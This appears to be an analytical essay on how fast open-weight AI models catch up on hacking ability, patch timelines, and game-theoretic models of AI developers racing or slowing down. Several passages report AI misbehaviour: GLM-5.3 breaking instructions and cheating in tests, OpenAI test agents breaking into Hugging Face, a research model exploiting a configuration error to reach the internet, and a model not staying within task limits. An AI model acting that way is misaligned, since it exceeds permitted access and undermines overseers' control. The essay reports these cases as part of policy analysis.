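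Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their best evidence is the test on Chrome flaws in which GLM-5.3 succeeded almost as often as Mythos Preview, a result Kumari (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is so small that it could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in raising the alarm about it, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

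High scores need checking, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests.

### What a lag means in capability

Suppose that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every d months. A follower that is L months behind can then complete tasks of

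2^(−L/d)

times the leader's length. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four months leaves the follower at 55% of the leader's task length, and a lag of seven months at 36%. If the leader can do work that takes an expert ten hours, the follower can do work that takes between 3.6 and 5.5 hours. Faster progress makes each month of lag count for more. If the doubling time fell to three months, a four-month lag would leave the follower at 40%.

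This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes smooth progress. The leaders jumped ahead in April, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July result whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

The amount of computing used also matters. The Decoder reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus Research allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. That is a factor of 3.4, more than the factor of 2.8 that separates a leader from a follower seven months behind. An attacker can therefore make up for an older model by paying for longer attempts, at least on tasks where more time helps, although the owner of the better model can pay for longer attempts too.

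The danger a model poses is not proportional to the length of the tasks it can complete. If breaking into a neglected company network takes two hours of expert work, a model with a four-hour horizon threatens that company as much as one with a ten-hour horizon. The difference in horizon matters for targets that take longer to break into.

### Cheaper models and repeated attempts

At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

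1 − 0.98⁷¹ = 76%.

But retrying works only if the failures are partly bad luck. A model that always gets stuck at the same step gains nothing from trying again, and GLM-5.2 tended to stall after step 11. Repeated attempts on a real network also give its defenders more chances to notice. Defenders can't see an attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws, so cheap models are probably more useful there.

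*AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, of models such as GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. XBOW argues that cheaper models recently crossed a threshold, since most mid-priced models can now finish moderately complex tasks that they struggled with six months earlier. XBOW's head of AI said that, given more time, these models sometimes overtake the leading ones. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws in its tests, compared with 40% for the older GPT-5.

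These results come from XBOW's own tests, and XBOW is a vendor that benefits when companies worry about being hacked. AISI has no such interest. The prices it reports support the claim about cost, but its results on the network attack are less favourable to the cheapest model.

### What agent frameworks add

The lag between models may be a poor measure of a lead if hacking ability depends heavily on the software around the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested this with a language model small enough to run on a home computer. They placed it in a framework with a pattern detector, a collection of hand-written attacks and a tool that confirmed when an attack crashed the program. The whole system found all nine flaws the researchers had planted. Without the hand-made parts, the same model couldn't prove any of them by causing a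 crash, and it identified the right line of code for only two.

A government that restricts one famous model could thus leave an equally dangerous system unrestricted. Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a project that searches automatically for better frameworks. On a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, the same model scored from about 20% to 80% depending on its framework. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a real web browser.

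The system's success in the experiment with planted flaws mostly reflects the expertise of its builders, who supplied the patterns and the attacks. People with that expertise were already dangerous, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems. The browser flaws AgentFlow found are more worrying because nobody had planted them, though finding them took a week on 192 specialised chips.

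Better frameworks also help strong models. Johnson reports that when Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source projects, they found 21 flaws working separately and 266 working together. Some of the difference may come from extra computation, since the coordinated run used 27 million tokens and the separate run used 6.5 million.

The same doubling time gives a rough value for a framework. If it multiplies the length of task a model can complete by k, it is worth

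d × log₂ k

months of progress. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a framework that doubles the task length is worth 4.7 months. An attacker who has it can erase a lag of that size if the defenders don't have it too. If both sides have it, the gap between them stays the same.

Restricting a model therefore still gives defenders time, but less than the lag suggests if attackers have the better frameworks. Riegler and colleagues call restriction "necessary but not sufficient" and want governments to test complete systems as well. Such tests would be hard to keep up to date, because attackers can change a framework in an afternoon and, as with ARTEX, share it for free.

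### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

After a flaw is found, somebody has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is, and the software's maintainers have to write, test and publish a patch. Users are protected only once they install it. By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

Anthropic reported the first results of Project Glasswing on 22 May, saying that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

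Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Firefox's improvement both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. Part of the tenfold increase therefore came from these techniques, which Mozilla could also use with a weaker model.

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and there the work piled up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, with these results by late May:

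| Stage | Number of serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the reported flaws were unchecked, because a few maintainers preferred to receive them straight away. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but people often rated them less serious than the model had. The biggest problem was a shortage of people. Some maintainers, already overwhelmed by poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

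Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's own update partly answers this by noting that most of the 90-day periods were still running and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Both points are reasonable for a count taken less than seven weeks after the project's launch. But outsiders can't check totals for flaws that remain secret, and the count of 10,000 covers the flaws partners found without showing how many they fixed.

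Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do the work. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

A model that is better at finding flaws can't speed up a project that is short of people to write fixes. If a small team can fix ten flaws a month and a model finds 100 in a week, the last fix comes ten months later, after a lead of four to seven months has ended. The team would do better to start with the worst flaws, or to let the model write patches and check them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

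### How much protection a few months buy

Suppose that half of the systems still at risk install a patch every h months. After t months, the share still open to attack is

2^(−t/h).

If h is 2 months, 25% of the systems are still open after four months. If h is 12 months, 79% are. A four-month lead can therefore protect most users of one product and few users of another. After seven months, the shares still open would be 9% and 67%.

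Part of the lead is gone before a patch comes out. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. With a four-month lead, that leaves three and a half months to install the patch, and the shares still open rise to 30% and 82%. If nobody checks the flaw for the first three months, only about two weeks are left for installation, and the shares rise to 84% and 97%.

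Because the share depends only on t/h, installing patches twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the time available. For the slow group, cutting h from 12 months to 6 would reduce the share open after four months from 79% to 63%. Developers would have to hold back comparable models for another four months to get the same result. Software makers can speed up installation without cooperation from rival AI developers, for instance by turning on automatic updates.

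A defender's head start also depends on when it gets access. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for nearly five months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had less than three.

Z.ai's two-week delay was about as long as an average repair takes. Its selected partners could have fixed a few urgent flaws in that time, but hardly anyone else could have installed the patches.

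### When a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find out what was wrong. This used to take scarce experts a lot of work. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

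By the autumn, an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped to users. Each attack took less than 48 hours to build, the fastest 12, and cost about $1,000 in computing. A user only had to visit a malicious web page for the attack to read files on their computer.

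An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more, because the researchers spent over $100,000 including preparation and early tests. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. But no provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

Users can't install an update before it is released, however promptly they update. For other software, users have to install a released patch themselves, and an exploit that takes two days to develop would arrive while almost all of them were still exposed. If half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch every two months, 98% are still vulnerable after two days.

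This makes the early months of a lead more valuable than the later ones. Publishing a fix was less dangerous while only vetted users had a model that could do this cheaply. Since August, anyone who can afford the computing has been able to use GLM-5.3 to study new fixes. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, which may still be too slow.

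### When more searching helps defenders

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, the advantage can shift from attackers to defenders. Attackers may benefit at first because they find flaws that defenders have missed. Once both sides search thoroughly enough, defenders benefit because few flaws are left to find.

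A small model shows how this works for software. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and that the two sides search independently. Defenders fix whatever they find at once. Attackers can then use

100p(1 − p)

flaws. When p is 10%, that is 9 flaws. It rises to 25 when p is 50% and falls back to 9 when p is 90%. Moderately good tools are thus the worst case for defenders, and excellent ones are no worse for them than poor ones.

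Slow patching changes this result. If a system gets timely fixes for only a share f of the flaws defenders find, attackers can use 100p(1 − fp) flaws there. When f is below a half, this number keeps rising as the tools improve. In the patching example, a four-month lead makes f 75% for systems with a two-month half-life and 21% for those with a twelve-month half-life. Better tools would eventually reduce the number of usable flaws in the first group but keep increasing it in the second.

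The model is too pessimistic about how much a defender gains by searching first. Attackers and defenders often use similar AI models, so they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender's search removes more of what the attacker would have found. Programmers also keep adding code with new flaws, which makes the model too optimistic in that respect.

The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 came in the early, dangerous part of this curve. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, summarised it as saying that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away and that all of society needed to respond. The agencies' forecast that strong hacking models would soon spread has held up well, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after that article appeared.

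Mozilla is more hopeful. After fixing its backlog of flaws, it wrote that defenders now have "a chance to win, decisively" (*The zero-days are numbered*). Until then, makers of important software had aimed only to make attacks too expensive for most people, because eliminating every exploitable flaw seemed unrealistic.

The Firefox experiment weakens that hope, since GLM-5.3 broke into six Firefox releases that came out after Mozilla's big repair effort. But it doesn't refute the hope, because the attacks relied on the delay before a fix reaches users, which Mozilla can shorten, and the same method failed against Chrome. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

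Browser makers are also unusually well placed to use a lead, because they have skilled security teams and software that updates itself. The ARTEX campaigns of the autumn succeeded mostly by exploiting old services, weak passwords and stolen keys, and better zero-day discovery does little to stop such attacks. An owner who has forgotten about a server won't patch it, even if the patch comes out early.

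## Whether competition speeds up capability gains

Competition could speed up the whole field or slow it down. A developer that expects rivals to catch up within months has a reason to start on its next model straight away. But rivals also split the market, copy each other and repeat each other's experiments, which makes research less rewarding. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveyed decades of economic research on how competition affects innovation and found no prediction that holds for every kind of market.

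### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models a race between n identical firms for a single invention. Each firm spends money on research, which gives it a success rate h, roughly its chance of making the invention in a given year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If the firms' luck is independent, their success rates add up, and the average wait for the first success is

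1 / (n × h) years.

Two firms that each have a success rate of 0.2 per year can expect a first success in 1/0.4 = 2.5 years. Five firms with a rate of 0.15 each can expect one in 1/0.75 = 1.33 years, even though each firm working alone would need 6.7 years on average instead of 5. Five firms would take longer than two only if their rates fell below 0.08 each.

The firms in a larger race invest less because each is less likely to win. In Loury's model, what a firm gains from slightly raising its own success rate is proportional to

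(a + r) / (a + r + h)²,

where a is the combined rate of its rivals and r is the interest rate. Among equal firms, this gain shrinks as rivals are added. A firm far ahead of all its rivals combined has the opposite incentive. With an interest rate of 0.05 and a success rate of 0.4, its gain from extra research rises by about a fifth when its rivals' combined rate goes from 0.1 to 0.2. A dominant developer might therefore speed up when challengers appear, while one of five equals would slow down if a sixth joined.

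Loury's result that more firms bring the invention sooner also requires that an increase in one firm's research cause only a small cut in the other firms' research. The effect disappears under other assumptions. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* presents a model in which the number of research projects and the effort put into each don't depend on the number of firms.

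Models of patent races also fit AI development imperfectly. Gilbert points out that in races like Loury's, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so no firm can build up a lead. But AI developers keep their data, code and earlier models. When past work counts and enough of it guarantees success, close rivals compete hard, but a firm that falls far behind gives up and the leader can reduce its effort. When success still depends partly on luck, the leader may rely on its past work and spend less, while a follower spends more to catch up.

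The first developer to reach a capability also doesn't get a patent that keeps the others out. Without such exclusive rights, more rivals usually mean a smaller reward for each innovator, according to Gilbert. But in other industries, Gilbert found little evidence that monopolies innovate more when it comes to new products, and some evidence that this kind of innovation thrives in competitive markets.

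### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Loury's model, firms can buy as much research as they like, but in practice chips and skilled researchers are scarce. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

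A small example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Each of n firms puts a share s of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its part of the industry's total speed, and its system is safe with probability 1 − s. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and otherwise nothing. In equilibrium,

s = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

When two firms compete, they put 33% of their resources into speed. The share rises to 40% with three firms and 44% with five. Because the pool of resources doesn't grow, the whole increase is taken from safety work.

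Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though each expects to be worse off for doing so. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra money on safety.

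Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different result about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown level. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. An extra rival can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how the modeller describes the danger.

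### Gan's three sources of pressure

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the pressure of competition from other reasons to hurry. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research into stronger AI. They use another 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers.

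Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety but postpones the reward. A developer delays by another month only if this reduces the danger enough. The danger here is the total hazard of losing control of the AI, added up over the whole period. Gan shows that the reduction from one more month must be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. The term π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps to win it. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the required reduction is 8.25% a month:

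- Impatience accounts for 0.25%.
- Shared hazard accounts for 0.5%, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5%.

If all three had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, only the 0.25% would remain. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as large a safety gain before it accepts a month's delay. Gan calculates what happens when the pressures are removed:

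| | Computing used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pressures | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without shared hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figure of 37 months comes from Gan's formula for the length of the period. The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 63 of those points (91%) if it is done first, but only 27 (39%) if shared hazard is removed first, because the two pressures multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

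These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure the behaviour of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers use half their computing for research, then picks the value of κ that produces that share. Impatience and shared hazard can't account for such a high share, so the rest has to come from the contest.

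If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If that chance is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour.

Adding developers also shortens the period in Gan's model, from 27.7 months with two developers to 18 with three and 14.6 with four. Each added developer brings its own computers, unlike in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But Gan assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever its rivals do. The model therefore omits one of the most likely ways competition speeds up progress, which is by persuading investors to pay for more chips.

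The model is also about a catastrophe that would destroy the developers' own prospects, whereas most victims of hacking are outsiders. Developers that cared little about these victims might not slow down much even under a common rule they chose themselves. Competition would then explain less of their speed than it does in Gan's scenario.

### Copying as a reason to hurry or to give up

Copying reduces the reward for being first. In an extreme case Gan considers, every developer publishes its findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead and all slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real copying takes months, so a leader can still gain from its next model, and it has less time to benefit from its current one before rivals copy it.

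In arbitrary units, suppose that a leader earns an extra 6 a month while its model is the best, that each new model costs 30, and that rivals match it m months after launch. The leader does best to launch a new model each time they catch up. If it launched sooner, it would be replacing a model that was still ahead. If it waited longer, it would lose months of extra income. Its monthly profit from leading is then

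6 − 30/m.

If the copying time m falls from 12 months to 7, the leader launches every 7 months instead of every 12, and its profit falls from 3.5 to 1.7. Below 5 months, leading is unprofitable, so the leader has no reason to build the next model. Theft of a model's weights also speeds up the leader, or removes its reason to build if it happens too soon, but the leader can't predict when a theft will end its lead.

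Open-weight models have been matching closed ones at hacking within four to seven months, yet the leading developers keep building new models. They may keep many customers after a rival catches up, or they may hope for a much larger reward from AGI. RAND describes two views of how long a lead in AGI would last. The first is that rivals would invest and imitate until the lead disappeared, as has happened with other technologies. The second is that AGI could let the leader stay ahead permanently. A developer that holds the second view may keep racing even if each model earns less than it cost.

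### Seventeen changes of leader

On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures show that the race is close, but they don't show that competition made any developer speed up. If four developers each released a new top-scoring model every 28 weeks, on evenly spaced dates, the lead would change every seven weeks even if none of them reacted to the others.

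The top score has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024, while leading developers have been launching models much more often than in 2023. They may be dividing the same progress into smaller steps. If so, customers get each improvement sooner, but the models a year later are no better than they would have been with fewer launches.

A steady rise doesn't prove that competition has no effect. Training runs have become far more expensive every year. If each further improvement is harder than the last, developers have to spend more to keep improving at the same rate, and competition may be why they are willing to. But customer demand could also explain the investment, since a company without rivals would still buy more chips if it expected them to pay for themselves.

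AISI found that AI models' progress in hacking had sped up. Stronger rivalry, better training methods or larger budgets could explain the change.

The restricted releases of April 2026 are evidence of fast announcements rather than fast development. OpenAI's announcement came only a week after Anthropic's, which looks like a clearer case of one company responding to another, but OpenAI was reportedly already finalising its model. A week is enough time to bring forward an announcement, but hardly enough to develop a model.

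Competition can speed up or delay a launch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when being first is valuable, especially if their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. For instance, a developer that is unsure how regulators will react to a new hacking model can wait until a rival releases one.

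### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies show more directly that they take rivals into account. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

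Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning resembles that of the release game, in which holding back a model prevents less harm once somebody else has released a similar one.

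In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, before Anthropic revised its own. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry.

Suppose each company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from existing models. After eight such releases, the risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ = 2.14), even though every company has followed the rule. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival gives some protection against this, because OpenAI can loosen its safeguards toward those of a less careful company but not below them.

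Anthropic's condition depends on what counts as a significant lead, and the company decides that itself. If the condition required a lead of several months in general ability, Anthropic would rarely have had to pause in the past two years, when the median leader on Epoch AI's index stayed on top for about seven weeks. A policy also only states what a company has reserved the right to do. In practice, both companies paused some of their training in 2026 despite close competition.

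Gan's model gives limited support to Anthropic's argument. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement a rule for all three would bring. Gan also finds cases where rivals speed up in response to a small slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in their model also slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously.

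In Gan's scenario, a slowdown by one developer still reduces the danger, whereas Anthropic feared that such a slowdown could increase it. But all the developers in Gan's model spend the same share on safety, so it can't be used to test what happens when a careful company gives up its lead to a careless one.

### Separating rivalry from progress in programming

To measure how much competition speeds up AI development, researchers would have to know how fast the same companies would have moved with fewer rivals. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, every player had a rival and only the risk of a setback varied, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the fast, unsafe option without one. The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June took one competitor's best public model off the market, but for less than three weeks, which is too short to change anybody's plans for training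 the next model.

Hacking is harder still to study because whenever developers make models better at programming, they also make them better at hacking. If a race for hacking skill in particular were driving progress, we would expect models to improve faster at hacking than at software work in general. AISI's estimates put the doubling time at 4.7 months in its hacking tests and 4.2 months in METR's software-engineering data. The tests differ too much for the small gap to mean anything, but they give no sign that hacking is improving faster.

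Competition for programmers' business may be driving both trends, but so may faster chips and better training methods, which even a company without rivals would want to use. Some developers train models specifically for hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Comparing such models with others that program equally well would show how much the hacking training adds, but not whether Z.ai would have done it without competitors.

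## When rivals can slow down

Two developers that would both rather go slower can keep an informal agreement to do so without a regulator, because they compete again with every new model. If one breaks the agreement, the other can go back to racing. Whether this threat deters a developer depends on how much it would gain by cheating, how soon its rival would notice and how much it cares about what happens afterwards.

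### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two developers agree to slow down. Each earns R per quarter when both hold back and P when both race. A developer that races while the other holds back earns T that quarter, where T > R > P. If either cheats, the other races in every later quarter, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

Let δ be the value of a unit of next quarter's earnings compared with a unit earned now. It is below 1 because developers are impatient and because the competition may end before then. Keeping to the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds when

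δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If R is 5, T is 8 and P is 2, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, keeping to the agreement is worth 50 and cheating is worth 26. At 0.4, keeping to it is worth 8.3 and cheating is worth 9.3, so the agreement collapses.

Slow detection makes restraint harder. If the rival notices cheating only after k quarters, δᵏ has to reach the same threshold, so a year's delay raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.84.

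A developer that expects its next model to win the race for good has little future income to lose, so its δ is low. If both developers knew exactly when the race would end, the agreement would fail from the start. Both would cheat in the last quarter because nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then have no reason for restraint in the quarter before, and so on back to the present. Competition over hacking models has no such end date, which favours restraint. But the same general-purpose models may lead to AGI, which some developers see as the end of the race.

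The threat must also be believable. A developer that slowed down because it feared a disaster may not want to bring that disaster closer just to punish a rival.

### A race against a rising safety limit

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how danger affects this kind of restraint. In its model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β.

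The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing together only as fast as the threshold rises. In the simplest version, the disaster has a constant yearly rate λ while the leader is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two limits:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
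- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

With α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, profits grow by about 10% a year when both firms race and by about 5% when both pace. Racing together therefore adds five percentage points of growth, which isn't worth a yearly risk of more than 5%. But a firm whose rival races regardless would give up 20 points of growth by slowing to half speed, so racing can continue until the risk reaches 20%.

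With a discount rate of 15%, each firm's expected future profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profits, are as follows:

| Yearly disaster rate | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Either | 8 months |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Either | 3.3 years |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing | Any length |

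At a rate of 10%, both firms would be much better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% of its payoff if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, which is enough to keep it racing too.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead by waiting while the follower races to catch up. Both then go on together. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing despite the danger. The leader loses less by waiting when safety research is faster. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits from 5% and 20% to 1% and 4%.

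The last column of the table comes from a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. Before deploying, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. The longer this delay, the more tempting it is to cheat. In this version, both firms could end up racing at any level of risk, even where they could also end up pacing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that firms that stop can't start again. When the danger is high and they can't monitor each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

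These models assume a disaster that ruins both companies, which a wave of hacking would not do. Suppose serious incidents happen at a rate of 20% a year but each costs the companies only a tenth of their future profits. This affects the payoffs as much as a ruinous disaster at a rate of 2% a year, and at that rate racing is the only outcome in this example. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took losses to society into account. Making developers pay for more of the damage would have a similar effect.

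### How much rivals should know about each other

Secrecy helps cheats, but openness can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. In their version, with two states, a state that is ahead on this measure wins with probability

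1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety to win. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the second effect is stronger, and public information is more dangerous than letting each state know only its own capability. If luck matters more, public information is safer. In one example, the switch comes when m, which measures how much a lead matters relative to luck, is 6.

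They illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and the Americans sped up their own satellite programme. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength and offered no proof. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly, but by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, because each had many other causes. The missile race shows how exaggerated claims that nobody can check may lead a rival to speed up.

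For AI developers, published test results are probably safer while several companies share the market, because a small lead then decides little. The results become more dangerous if developers think the next model will decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states take less care when the loser's safety matters too, which is closer to the situation with hacking, since attackers can use the runner-up's model. When states don't know even their own capabilities, with an enmity of 0.8 and equal weight on both sides' safety, each chooses only 60% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's counted.

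An outside evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close that company is to its rivals. This would preserve some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

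Around the same time, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it said had no part in the attack. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

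OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the attack and Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

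A second, broader pause followed on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape their test environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the surrounding software.

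OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the company's models now practise on stored copies of web pages. In late September, OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

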